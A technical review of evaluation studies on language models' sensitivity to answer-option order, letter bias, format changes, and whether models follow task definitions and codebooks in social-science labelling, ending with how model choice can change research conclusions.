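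Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices, because the position of those choices then affects which one it picks. In one such question, about what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, the options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". The evidence is indirect because neither model output its confidence. The gap was larger on tests where the models made more errors. The models also agreed that more than one option could well be right in over 94% of the order-sensitive cases, but this is weak evidence without the same figure for the other questions.

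Later work supports the part about uncertainty. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) used the probabilities that 41 open models gave to each answer letter. For a typical model and benchmark, if you compare a question whose answer changes with the option order to one whose answer doesn't, the top two options are closer in probability for the first question about 85% of the time. The relationship also held among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so it isn't just that hard questions are unstable.

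### Separating letters from positions

When an option moves from first to last, its letter normally changes from A to D as well. A model might favour the first line of a list, or it might favour the letter A, and an ordinary shuffle can't tell the two apart. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated them with three kinds of reversal. For a question about which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun, the versions would look like this:

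| Version | First line | Second line | Third line | Fourth line | What changes for each option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A. Mercury | B. Venus | C. Earth | D. Mars | |
| Letters reversed | D. Mercury | C. Venus | B. Earth | A. Mars | Letter only |
| Whole lines reversed | D. Mars | C. Earth | B. Venus | A. Mercury | Position only |
| Contents reversed | A. Mars | B. Earth | C. Venus | D. Mercury | Letter and position |

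The measure was how often a model's chosen option changed when the answer letters, the option positions or both were reversed. On MMLU, Google's PaLM 2 changed 15.9% of its answers when only the letters were reversed, 25.6% when only the positions were, and 32.1% when both were. Across three commercial models and six benchmarks, position mattered more than letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. The open Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

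Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They first moved every correct answer to the same letter to show how strong the overall preference can be. Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the answer was always A, and fell to 41.2% when it was always D. They then measured the preference with the standard deviation of recalls, where the recall for each letter is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is that letter. The standard deviation is zero if all four recalls are equal.

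For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual layout. Putting the letters in a random order, such as B, D, A, C, breaks the link between letter and position. This barely changed the standard deviation (5.1), so the preference had followed the letters. The standard deviation fell to 1.0 when the letters were removed and the model had to write out its chosen option. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letters are the main cause across their 20 models and that preferences for positions are weaker and irregular. They also criticised Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for blaming position without testing the letters.

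The two results for GPT-3.5 can both be right, because they measure different things. If a model favours the earlier of two close options on some questions and the later on others, these preferences cancel out in the recalls, but Wei and colleagues' figure includes every changed answer. GPT-3.5 could therefore consistently favour certain letters while its individual answers depended more on position. Removing the letters also changes how models give their answers and, for the open models, how those answers are scored, which may explain some of the drop. Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the random relabelling on 11 open models, found that the effect varied widely, and judged it inconclusive. When they replaced A to D with rare symbols, most models' preferences became stronger.

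### A worked rotation and the PriDe correction

Four options can appear in 24 orders. Running all of them takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use cyclic permutation, which moves every option down one place and the last to the top. Four rotations put each option at each letter once.

Imagine a weak model that, going by content alone, gives Mercury a probability of 45%, Venus 30%, Earth 15% and Mars 10%. It also has a habit of giving the letter A twice the weight of any other letter. Multiplying the two and rescaling each row to 100% gives these probabilities:

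| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mercury 62% | Venus 21% | Earth 10% | Mars 7% | Mercury |
| 2 | Mars 18% | Mercury 41% | Venus 27% | Earth 14% | Mercury |
| 3 | Earth 26% | Mars 9% | Mercury 39% | Venus 26% | Mercury |
| 4 | Venus 46% | Earth 12% | Mars 8% | Mercury 35% | Venus |

The model gets the question wrong only in the fourth rotation, where its second choice is option A. Averaging each planet's probability over the rows gives Mercury 44% and Venus 30%. This corrects the error but takes four runs per question.

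PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, is cheaper. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to

prior(letter) × belief(option shown at that letter),

where the prior is the model's preference for the letter whatever it stands for. To estimate the prior, PriDe takes the geometric mean of each column. Every planet appears once in every column, so the beliefs contribute equally to all four and only the prior differs. The geometric means are 34% for A and 17% for each of the others, or 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% after rescaling. Dividing the fourth row by these figures gives Venus 46/40 = 1.15 and Mercury 35/20 = 1.75, so Mercury wins. The method never uses the correct answer.

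PriDe needs fewer runs because it estimates the prior, the model's preference for certain letters, on a few questions and uses the average for the rest. For 1,000 four-option questions, testing all 24 orders would take 24,000 runs and testing only the rotations would take 4,000. PriDe would take 1,150 if it rotated the options on 50 questions and ran the other 950 once. This works to the extent that a model's letter preference is similar from question to question. Zheng and colleagues found it moderately similar even across subjects, though accuracy sometimes slipped when the subjects were very different.

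### How often answers change and where they land

Under rotation, a model that sticks to one option chooses each letter exactly once. Only questions whose answer changes can make the totals uneven. From this, Ok and colleagues derive an exact identity for a common bias score, the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each letter:

bias score = flip rate × positional skew.

A question counts towards the flip rate here if the model's answer changes in any rotation, and the positional skew is the same standard deviation computed only on those questions. Suppose model X changes its answer on 40% of questions, and 40% of its answers to those questions are A, with the rest spread evenly. Model Y changes its answer on only 10%, but 85% of its answers to those questions are A, again with the rest spread evenly. Both choose A 31% of the time overall and have the same bias score, although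 X changes its answer on four times as many questions.

Ok and colleagues used the two factors to compare PriDe with a method from Wei and colleagues, which asks each question in one order and its reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option and picks the highest product. The figures are averages over open models and benchmarks with at least three options:

| Correction | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter for the correct answer | Model pairs that swap rank between rotations | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer every time |
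| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged. If its assumption held exactly for each question, removing the prior would make the answers agree in every rotation. Actual preferences differ from the estimated average, so some answers stop changing and nearly as many start. Combining an order with its reverse stopped the answers changing on about a third of the questions where they had changed, but about two in five of those settled on a wrong option. So a lower flip rate after a correction is weak evidence that the answers have improved.

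### Effects on rankings

Alzahrani and colleagues studied how much these preferences matter to someone choosing a model from a leaderboard. They ranked 11 open models from 2023 on MMLU, then made small changes to the test, which moved models by up to eight places. This widely cited figure covers several kinds of change, including replacing the option letters with rare symbols, putting every correct answer at the same letter and using a different scoring method, so it is not the effect of shuffling alone.

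The researchers tested shuffling separately, on the three subjects they had checked by hand. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, losing 8.3 points, and Llama-2-13B-chat rose from ninth to fifth. The three subjects together have only about 300 questions, and the models in fourth, fifth and sixth place after the shuffle were within 0.6 points of each other, so some of the movement is probably chance. Yi-6B's fall, however, is large enough to suggest a real effect.

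Fixing the correct answer at one letter was more disruptive because models favour different letters. Llama-2-7B scored 66.4% when the answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D, while Mistral-7B did worst with A. This tests for bias rather than simulating a realistic leaderboard change, since no real benchmark puts every answer at one letter. Small edits to the instruction, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely affected the ranking.

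### Newer and reasoning models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the fixed-letter test on newer models, first asking for a direct answer and then asking the models to think step by step. They also ran the step-by-step version on a smaller sample in four other languages. The table gives the accuracy gap, in points, between the best and worst letters for the correct answer.

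| Model | English, direct | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

The smallest model was more biased than the rest, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased, but size was a poor guide among the others. Qwen3-235B, for example, had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B when answering directly. Reasoning helped more consistently. Thinking step by step shrank the gap for most models in English, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed even less bias in its thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering. Zheng and colleagues had found little benefit from step-by-step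 prompts in GPT-3.5, so the benefit seems to be a feature of newer models. The gaps were large in Chinese and Arabic, so a test in English alone can miss a strong preference.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and gave them to eight reasoning models from 2025 and earlier. The shuffle had no meaningful effect on their performance. However, high scores leave little room for instability. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, and any answer that changed must have been wrong either before or after the shuffle, so if its score stayed the same, at most 2.4% of its answers could have changed. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that ran every order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was roughly 60–95%. A model that gives stable answers on an easy test may therefore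 be less stable on a harder one.

Ok and colleagues provide the missing baseline by also repeating the identical prompt. They asked three closed models for a one-letter answer to MMLU questions:

| Model | Answers that differ when the same order is repeated | Answers that differ between two orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

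Only GPT-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed. For the other two models, reordering had no detectable effect beyond ordinary variation between runs. Both columns compare two runs. Comparing more runs gives answers more chances to change at random, so setting GPT-6.1-sol's flip rate over all four rotations (3.6%) against the repeat floor of 1.7% would wrongly suggest an effect of order. The same caution applies to *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), which tests models that read both text and images and counts an item as unstable if any of six orders changes the answer. Song and colleagues' flip rate of 10% for GPT-6.1-sol came from different questions, and interpreting it would require a repeat floor on those questions.

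### Replacing an option or hiding the question

Adding "none of these" changes what the model has to work out, though it is sometimes grouped with reordering as a change to the options. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters with four ways of replacing an option. In three, the correct option stayed and a wrong one became "None of these", "All of the above" or a combination such as "Both A and B". In the fourth, "None of these" replaced the correct option and so became the right answer.

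Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly raised most models' accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. If models rarely choose that phrase, their guesses fall among three options instead of four, which could explain the gain. "All of the above" and "Both A and B" generally lowered accuracy on MMLU but made little difference on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options.

Replacing the correct option with "None of these" caused the largest losses. A model can do well on an ordinary question by choosing the most plausible option, even with low confidence that it is right. After the replacement, it has to reject every other option, which takes more knowledge. The loss is therefore a different kind of failure from changing an answer after a shuffle. The exception was MUSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, where accuracy rose. Kodavali and Singh observed that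 models tended to pick "None of these" when a question had only two or three options, whatever the others were, which raises accuracy when that answer is correct.

Shuffling the options also can't show whether a model needs the question to choose correctly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the question in 400 legal multiple-choice items, placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and had three models choose. Their success rates, averaged over the positions, stayed within 2.2 points of those for the original order. The models were using a clue in the wording of the correct option, which moves with the option when the order changes.

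### The same question in four formats

Removing the options altogether is a bigger change. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same items in every format, so that differences in topic could not explain differences in score. They took 11,842 multiple-choice questions and had language models rewrite each one as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question, with three wordings per format. Other models checked the rewrites, and human annotators judged that about 92% of a sample kept the original answer. A model counted as solving an item in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right.

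GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 76.7% of the test items in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. Much of that difference comes from the formats themselves. Random guessing would solve half of the true/false items, and about 58% of items in at least one of the true/false and multiple-choice formats. GLM4-9B also solved only 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank items, so it could not have solved more than that in all four formats. The comparison is still informative, because the model answered about half of the items it could complete without options incorrectly in at least one other format. The larger GLM4-32B did better, solving 89.9% in at least one format and 26.0% in all four.

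Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone raised GLM4-9B's multiple-choice score from 47.7% to 53.2%, but the share of items it solved in all four formats stayed at 12.1%. Training on all four formats raised that share to 19.6%. A model can therefore score higher on multiple-choice questions through practice with the format, without answering the same questions more reliably in other formats.

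## Experiments that change the task definition

Changing the task definition should change some answers, unlike rewording a prompt or shuffling its options, so an unchanged answer can be wrong. For example, ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, counts any demonstration of three or more people, while the Mass Mobilization Protest Data (MMPD) counts only those of 50 or more. Mamaev and colleagues gave three models a note about a dozen or so people who protested outside a high school to demand a school board member's resignation. The event qualifies under ACLED's rule but not under MMPD's, so a model that gave the same label under both would be stable but wrong under one of them. All three models changed their label to match the definition.

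A model may change its labels when given a new definition without applying that definition correctly, so it helps to measure sensitivity and adherence separately. Definition sensitivity is the share of labels that change when one definition replaces a competing one. Definition adherence is how often a model follows the definition in the prompt when it conflicts with the usual meaning of the label. A model that changes many of the wrong labels can have high sensitivity and low adherence.

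### Early evidence that models ignored their instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described the task properly. Others contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long, or a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news. Models given between 4 and 256 solved examples learned just as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones.

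The solved examples may explain that result, because they show what the task is and make the instruction redundant. But even without examples, the smaller version of T0, an early model trained to follow instructions, did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones. Only T0++, which was trained on the most datasets, scored differently with every kind of template, and it still did surprisingly well with the bad ones. Webson and Pavlick concluded that such models can be too robust, because they do the familiar task regardless of the instruction.

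Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, deleted parts of task definitions and retrained the models each time. For the largest model, T5-XL, deleting everything about the labels lowered the average score from 53.6 to 43.9, about the same as having no definition (44.3). Deleting the description of the input lowered the score by only 2 points. A short form listing the labels and a few basic facts about the task did as well as the full definition. The researchers also used a program to cut every phrase whose removal did not lower performance. It removed about 60% of the text, and T5-XL's score rose by about 3 points.

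*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) brought these tests to social science. Social scientists write codebooks that define each category and give rules for borderline cases. Two codebooks can define the same word differently. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them. A model that labels texts by a general sense of the word "protest" can't follow both codebooks.

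In one of their tests, they added a note to a category saying that it doesn't apply to documents that discuss an elephant, and a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it must answer correctly with both additions, with only the note, with only the sentence, and with neither. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly. This was partly because the models mislabelled many of the unaltered texts, which limited how many they could pass, but other results also suggested that they were relying on the category names. Both models scored lower when the names were swapped or replaced with neutral labels. Mistral-7B's score rose when the definitions were removed from a codebook that already lacked clarifications and examples. In one case, the model chose the label "rally" for a text that contained the word but fitted the codebook's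 definition of a demonstration.

### Replacing one expert definition with another

Mamaev and colleagues tested newer models on changes a researcher might actually make. They collected 25 definitions of six concepts from published codebooks and studies, five for protest and four each for assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. They also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice, keeping the rules the same, which made 39 prompts in total. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each text as included, excluded or indeterminate. Indeterminate meant that the text lacked a fact the definition required. Only the definition changed between prompts for the same concept.

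For any two definitions d and d′, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = (1/|U|) Σ 1[y(u, d) ≠ y(u, d′)],

where U is the set of texts that the model labelled under both definitions, y(u, d) is the label of text u under definition d, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Definition sensitivity is the average of this rate over all pairs of competing definitions, which means ten pairs for protest and six for each other concept. The paraphrase floor is the average over pairs of wordings of the same definition. In each cell of the table, the first figure is definition sensitivity and the second is the paraphrase floor, both in percent.

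| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

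Definition sensitivity ranged from 2.9% to 61.0%, and the floors ranged from 1.4% to 22.2%. Sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor in all 18 cells, so wording alone doesn't explain the definitions' effect on the labels.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the texts and on which definitions are compared. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases of protest and assassination, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism, so sensitivity for these concepts is probably higher than it would be on ordinary news. They drew the hate speech texts at random, and no model classified more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change. Switching between two editions of the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook changed the labels of 9.7–20.3% of the protest texts, while switching between its 2021 edition and the Cross-National Time-Series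 Data Archive (CNTS) definition changed 60.8–71.9%. Adding or dropping a definition like the CNTS one would therefore change the average considerably.

The share of texts each model counted as protests may matter more to researchers than the share of labels that changed. All the figures in this table come from the same 3,249 texts.

| Definition of protest | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
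| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNTS | 9.1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| MMPD | 11.4% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| ACLED | 29.7% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2024 | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2021 | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

Ranked by the number of protests counted, the definitions come in the same order for every model, and the choice of definition generally affected the count more than the choice of model. The exception is ACLED's definition, under which Sonnet counted about twice as many protests as the other two models. The models labelled many of the remaining texts indeterminate. Under the CNTS definition, Gemma gave 63.2% of the texts this label, so a researcher who needs a yes or no for every text could report anything from 9% to 72% protests, depending on how they count those texts.

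### Evidence that the models applied the rules

Definition sensitivity can be high even when the wrong labels change. For example, a model that included every text when the definition was short and excluded every text when it was long could have a sensitivity near 100% and a low paraphrase floor without applying either definition. Cases where the definitions determine which way a label should change give more direct evidence that a model is applying them.

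The two editions of the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook provide such a case, because the 2024 edition dropped labour strikes and pickets by striking workers. The disagreement between the editions was only 1.5 to 1.7 times each model's paraphrase floor for protest, so the number of changed labels alone is fairly weak evidence. But nearly all the changes went in the expected direction. Gemma changed 264 texts from included to excluded and 10 from excluded to included. The corresponding counts were 284 and 8 for Qwen, and 309 and 14 for Sonnet.

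Sonnet's net loss of 295 texts should have lowered its share of protests by 9 percentage points, but the share fell by only 1.7. About 240 more texts must therefore have moved from indeterminate to included than the other way, and the exclusion of strikes doesn't explain this shift.

Another check uses two definitions of assassination from the Global Terrorism Database. One counts attempts, and the other also requires that the target dies, so any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition, 90.4–95.5% were also included under the looser one, which means that up to about one in ten was classified inconsistently. Like metamorphic tests for software, this check can be done without knowing the correct answers.

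The models also seemed to understand the definitions. When asked what the protest and assassination definitions required, they answered 48 or 49 of 50 questions correctly. Mamaev and colleagues describe three other cases in detail. In these, as with the nurses' picket, each model's stated reason for excluding the text was the clause on which the definitions differ. These are selected examples, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its label.

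### Weak points in the study

The highest sensitivity, Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news, provides almost no information about individual texts. The texts are single-sentence claims, but applying the definitions requires facts that a single sentence rarely contains, such as how a news outlet works. Sonnet received the claims in twelve batches of up to 50 and usually gave every claim in a batch the same label. It excluded nearly every claim under one definition and called nearly every claim indeterminate under two others. Under the original wording of a fourth definition, it called four batches indeterminate and excluded the other eight.

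These batch-level decisions are enough to reproduce the published figures. Labels under the fourth definition differ from those under the first on a third of the texts and from those under the other two on two-thirds. Labels under the first differ from those under the other two on nearly all texts, and the other two give matching labels. The six rates (33, 67, 67, 100, 100 and 0) average about 61%. Sonnet excluded everything under both paraphrases of the fourth definition, so the labels differ between the three pairs of wordings on 33%, 33% and 0% of the texts, an average of 22%. When Sonnet labelled one of the four indeterminate batches again with the identical prompt, all 50 labels changed. Mamaev and colleagues report all this and treat the sample as twelve batches instead of 600 texts. Without this cell, the highest sensitivity in the study is 53.7% and the highest floor is 15.2%.

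Sonnet's labels also varied between identical runs. Its repeat floor for assassination was 12.2%, nearly the same as its paraphrase floor of 12.1%, so there is no evidence that rewording the definition had its own effect. For protest, the repeat floor was 5.0% and the paraphrase floor was 12.0%. These estimates come from only 182 repeated labels across the two concepts, but both floors are far below Sonnet's sensitivity of 47–49%, so chance variation can't explain the main result. For Gemma and Qwen, the researchers assumed a repeat floor of zero because they had set both models to answer deterministically. A second run on a different platform reproduced about 99% of the two models' labels on the other four concepts.

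Mamaev and colleagues also left out a planned analysis that would have tested adherence to the definitions more directly. They had intended to calculate disagreement separately for each feature on which two definitions conflict, such as the minimum crowd size, to show whether labels changed mainly on the texts where that feature mattered. They disclose that they reported the overall averages instead.

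### Moving definitions to other labels

Another kind of experiment keeps all the definitions but attaches them to the wrong labels. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tried every way of matching definitions to labels in four datasets. In one of them, the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4's agreement with the correct labels, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.83 with the right definitions and averaged 0.74 over the five wrong arrangements. If it had followed the definitions perfectly, the average would have been about −0.2, so it mostly kept to the ordinary meanings. The definitions had more influence on hate speech labels, where agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.27. GPT-4 declined to answer when given completely false definitions of the three sentence relations.

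Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used a similar method that records what the model did instead of following the definition. They took three political datasets: American protest reports from the Crowd Counting Consortium, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. In each codebook they moved every definition to a different label. For example, the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination", the definition of an assassination under "terrorism", and so on. If the text describes a riot, the answer falls into one of four groups:

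- "Assassination" follows the definition in the prompt.
- "Riot" keeps the original label.
- "Terrorism", or any other label on the list, matches neither.
- A reply that names no label on the list is invalid.

Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten such rearrangements. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen label would match the reassigned definition.

| Dataset | Follows definition | Keeps original label | Matches neither | Invalid | Random choice |
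| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Manifestos (49 labels) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions about as often as random guessing would, but it didn't ignore them. On the Pakistani reports, it kept the original label only 21% of the time, whereas with the unaltered codebook it had an F1 score of 0.55 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is usually close to accuracy). Reassigning the definitions therefore probably changed at least a third of its answers, mostly to labels that were wrong under both the original and the reassigned definitions.

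The larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the reassigned definitions more often than Mistral-7B on the protest and Pakistani reports (24.5% for each), but never on the manifestos. It also kept the original label more often than Mistral-7B did on the same texts, in 45–57% of cases. These figures are less reliable because they come from 200 texts per dataset and a single rearrangement.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, which means they trained the models further on labelled examples, and then repeated the test. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Definition adherence fell by 3 to 4 points on the protest reports and rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points. This makes sense because every training example pairs a text with its original label, so the training doesn't reward a model for following the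 definition. The fine-tuned models also scored higher with the unaltered codebook, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop in adherence on the protest reports.

Labelled examples in the prompt influenced answers much more than definitions did. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two labels, "protest" and "rally", and included similar texts with their labels as examples. Measured against the swapped definitions, Mistral-7B scored 0.22 when the examples kept their original labels and 0.57 when those labels were swapped too. The 70B model went from 0.28 to 0.60. Both models can therefore use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, but they learn the new meaning more readily from examples than from a written definition. A project that updates its codebook but keeps its old examples may keep getting labels that fit the old rules.

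### Better codebooks and the order of their entries

Definitions can still help in ordinary labelling, despite the low scores when they are reassigned. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a task with 15 kinds of political event. The categories depend on fine distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. The average F1 score rose from 0.457 with the label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with a codebook that added examples and rules for difficult cases.

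The researchers then reversed the order of the codebook's entries, which shouldn't change any answer. The reversal changed 25.5% of predictions with the short definitions and 21.2% with the fuller codebook. With the fuller codebook, the average model changed about 66 of its 312 labels, but accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, a net gain of two correct labels.

If a study replaced the codebook and found that 25% of labels had changed, the new rules would not necessarily be the cause, because these models change nearly as many labels when the rules stay the same and only their order changes. When a prompt contains many definitions, the appropriate baseline therefore includes reordering as well as paraphrasing. Mamaev and colleagues put only one definition in each prompt, so they had no list to reorder.

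He and colleagues also changed the label names. When neutral names such as "LABEL_1" replaced the real ones, the models scored 0.57 with the short definitions and 0.52 with the fuller codebook. When the real names were attached to the wrong definitions, the scores fell to 0.11 and 0.08. Part of that drop may come from the prompt itself, because its instructions still used the original names. One rule said that a protest held to make a request should be labelled "protest", even though that name was now attached to another definition, so a model that followed the rule would have lost points. The researchers say that the test therefore can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of contradictions in the prompt.

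### Whether the main findings conflict

Mamaev and colleagues found that labels depend on the definition in the prompt, while Mishra and colleagues found that models rarely follow it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the difference between sensitivity (whether labels change when the definition changes) and adherence (whether the new labels fit the new definition). On the Pakistani reports, Mistral-7B changed many labels but seldom chose the right new one, so it might well have counted as sensitive by the measure that Mamaev and colleagues used.

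The studies also changed different parts of the task. Mamaev and colleagues moved the boundary of a concept, for instance by raising the minimum crowd size for a protest, and had the models answer "include" or "exclude", words that don't suggest a particular definition of protest. Mishra and colleagues kept the boundaries and changed the names, so a correct answer could require calling a riot an assassination. They acknowledge that this tests the link between labels and definitions, not new category boundaries.

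There is good evidence that familiar names cause much of the difficulty. In He and colleagues' experiments, models did far better with neutral names than with swapped ones, although the contradictory instructions account for some of the gap. Mishra and colleagues also tried neutral names in their two-label swap, with examples that still followed the original arrangement. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.22 to 0.48 and the 70B model's from 0.28 to 0.45. But on the Pakistani reports both scores rose by only about 0.03, so familiar names don't explain all of the difficulty.

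Mamaev and colleagues also used newer models, from 2026, while Mishra and colleagues used open models from 2024 and earlier. The elephant test suggests that a model's age or size matters, because the older models still did badly when the test changed the boundary of a category. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that models always fall back on what they already believe. It warns that models "will confidently apply incorrect definitions when provided", and that poorly designed task definitions could therefore cause systematic errors.

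| Models | Boundary of a concept changes | Definitions move to other labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older open models | Poor results in Halterman and Keith's elephant test | Mistral-7B follows the definition in 3–13% of cases |
| Models from 2026 | Labels change 1.8 to 7.0 times as often as after a paraphrase | Not tested by Mamaev and colleagues or Mishra and colleagues |

The most informative next experiment would be to run the reassignment test on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, which have not yet been given it. If these models follow the reassigned definitions, then the earlier test found low adherence mostly because its models were older or weaker. If they keep the original labels, then models that respond to a new boundary can still fail to follow a definition that contradicts a familiar name.

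A full comparison would also run the older models on the competing protest definitions. All the models would label the same texts, once with the real category names and once with neutral ones. Human experts would label those texts under each definition, so that researchers could count how many of the models' label changes were correct. Repeated and paraphrased prompts would give two baselines for how often labels change when the definition stays the same. The Crowd Counting Consortium's reports would suit this comparison because both studies already use them, and the consortium's two codebook editions provide a real rule change to test.

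Both explanations are probably partly right, based on the existing evidence. The competing definitions are the more relevant test for most social scientists, because real codebooks don't label riots as assassinations. Reassignment is closer to the situation of a researcher whose technical term has a very different everyday meaning.

### Effects on research conclusions

Social scientists usually use labels to answer a further question, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model's labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference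 between two groups of texts. For each, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the model's, and compared whether the difference was statistically significant and which group was higher.

Their overall measure of error is

risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2,

where the false-positive rate covers hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, and the other two rates cover hypotheses that have one. The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. For comparison, suppose someone ignored the texts and drew conclusions at random, reporting no difference half the time and each direction a quarter of the time. The risk would be (50 + 50 + 25) / 2 = 62.5%. The smallest models were therefore not much better than guessing. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may be lower for current ones.

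A researcher who deliberately picked the model and prompt could get almost any result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Like the results for the best and worst prompt layouts, these are extremes, taken over 90 or more combinations. The choice of prompt typically had a small effect, accounting for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 8% for how accurately the model labelled the texts and 21% for the nature of the task.

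The best predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the result was to the threshold for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05. Near the threshold, the error rate approached 70%. Some of these errors reflect practically no difference in the evidence. For example, a p-value of 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with the model's labels is counted as a missed effect. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but defend the measure because social scientists commonly report results as significant or not. They also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

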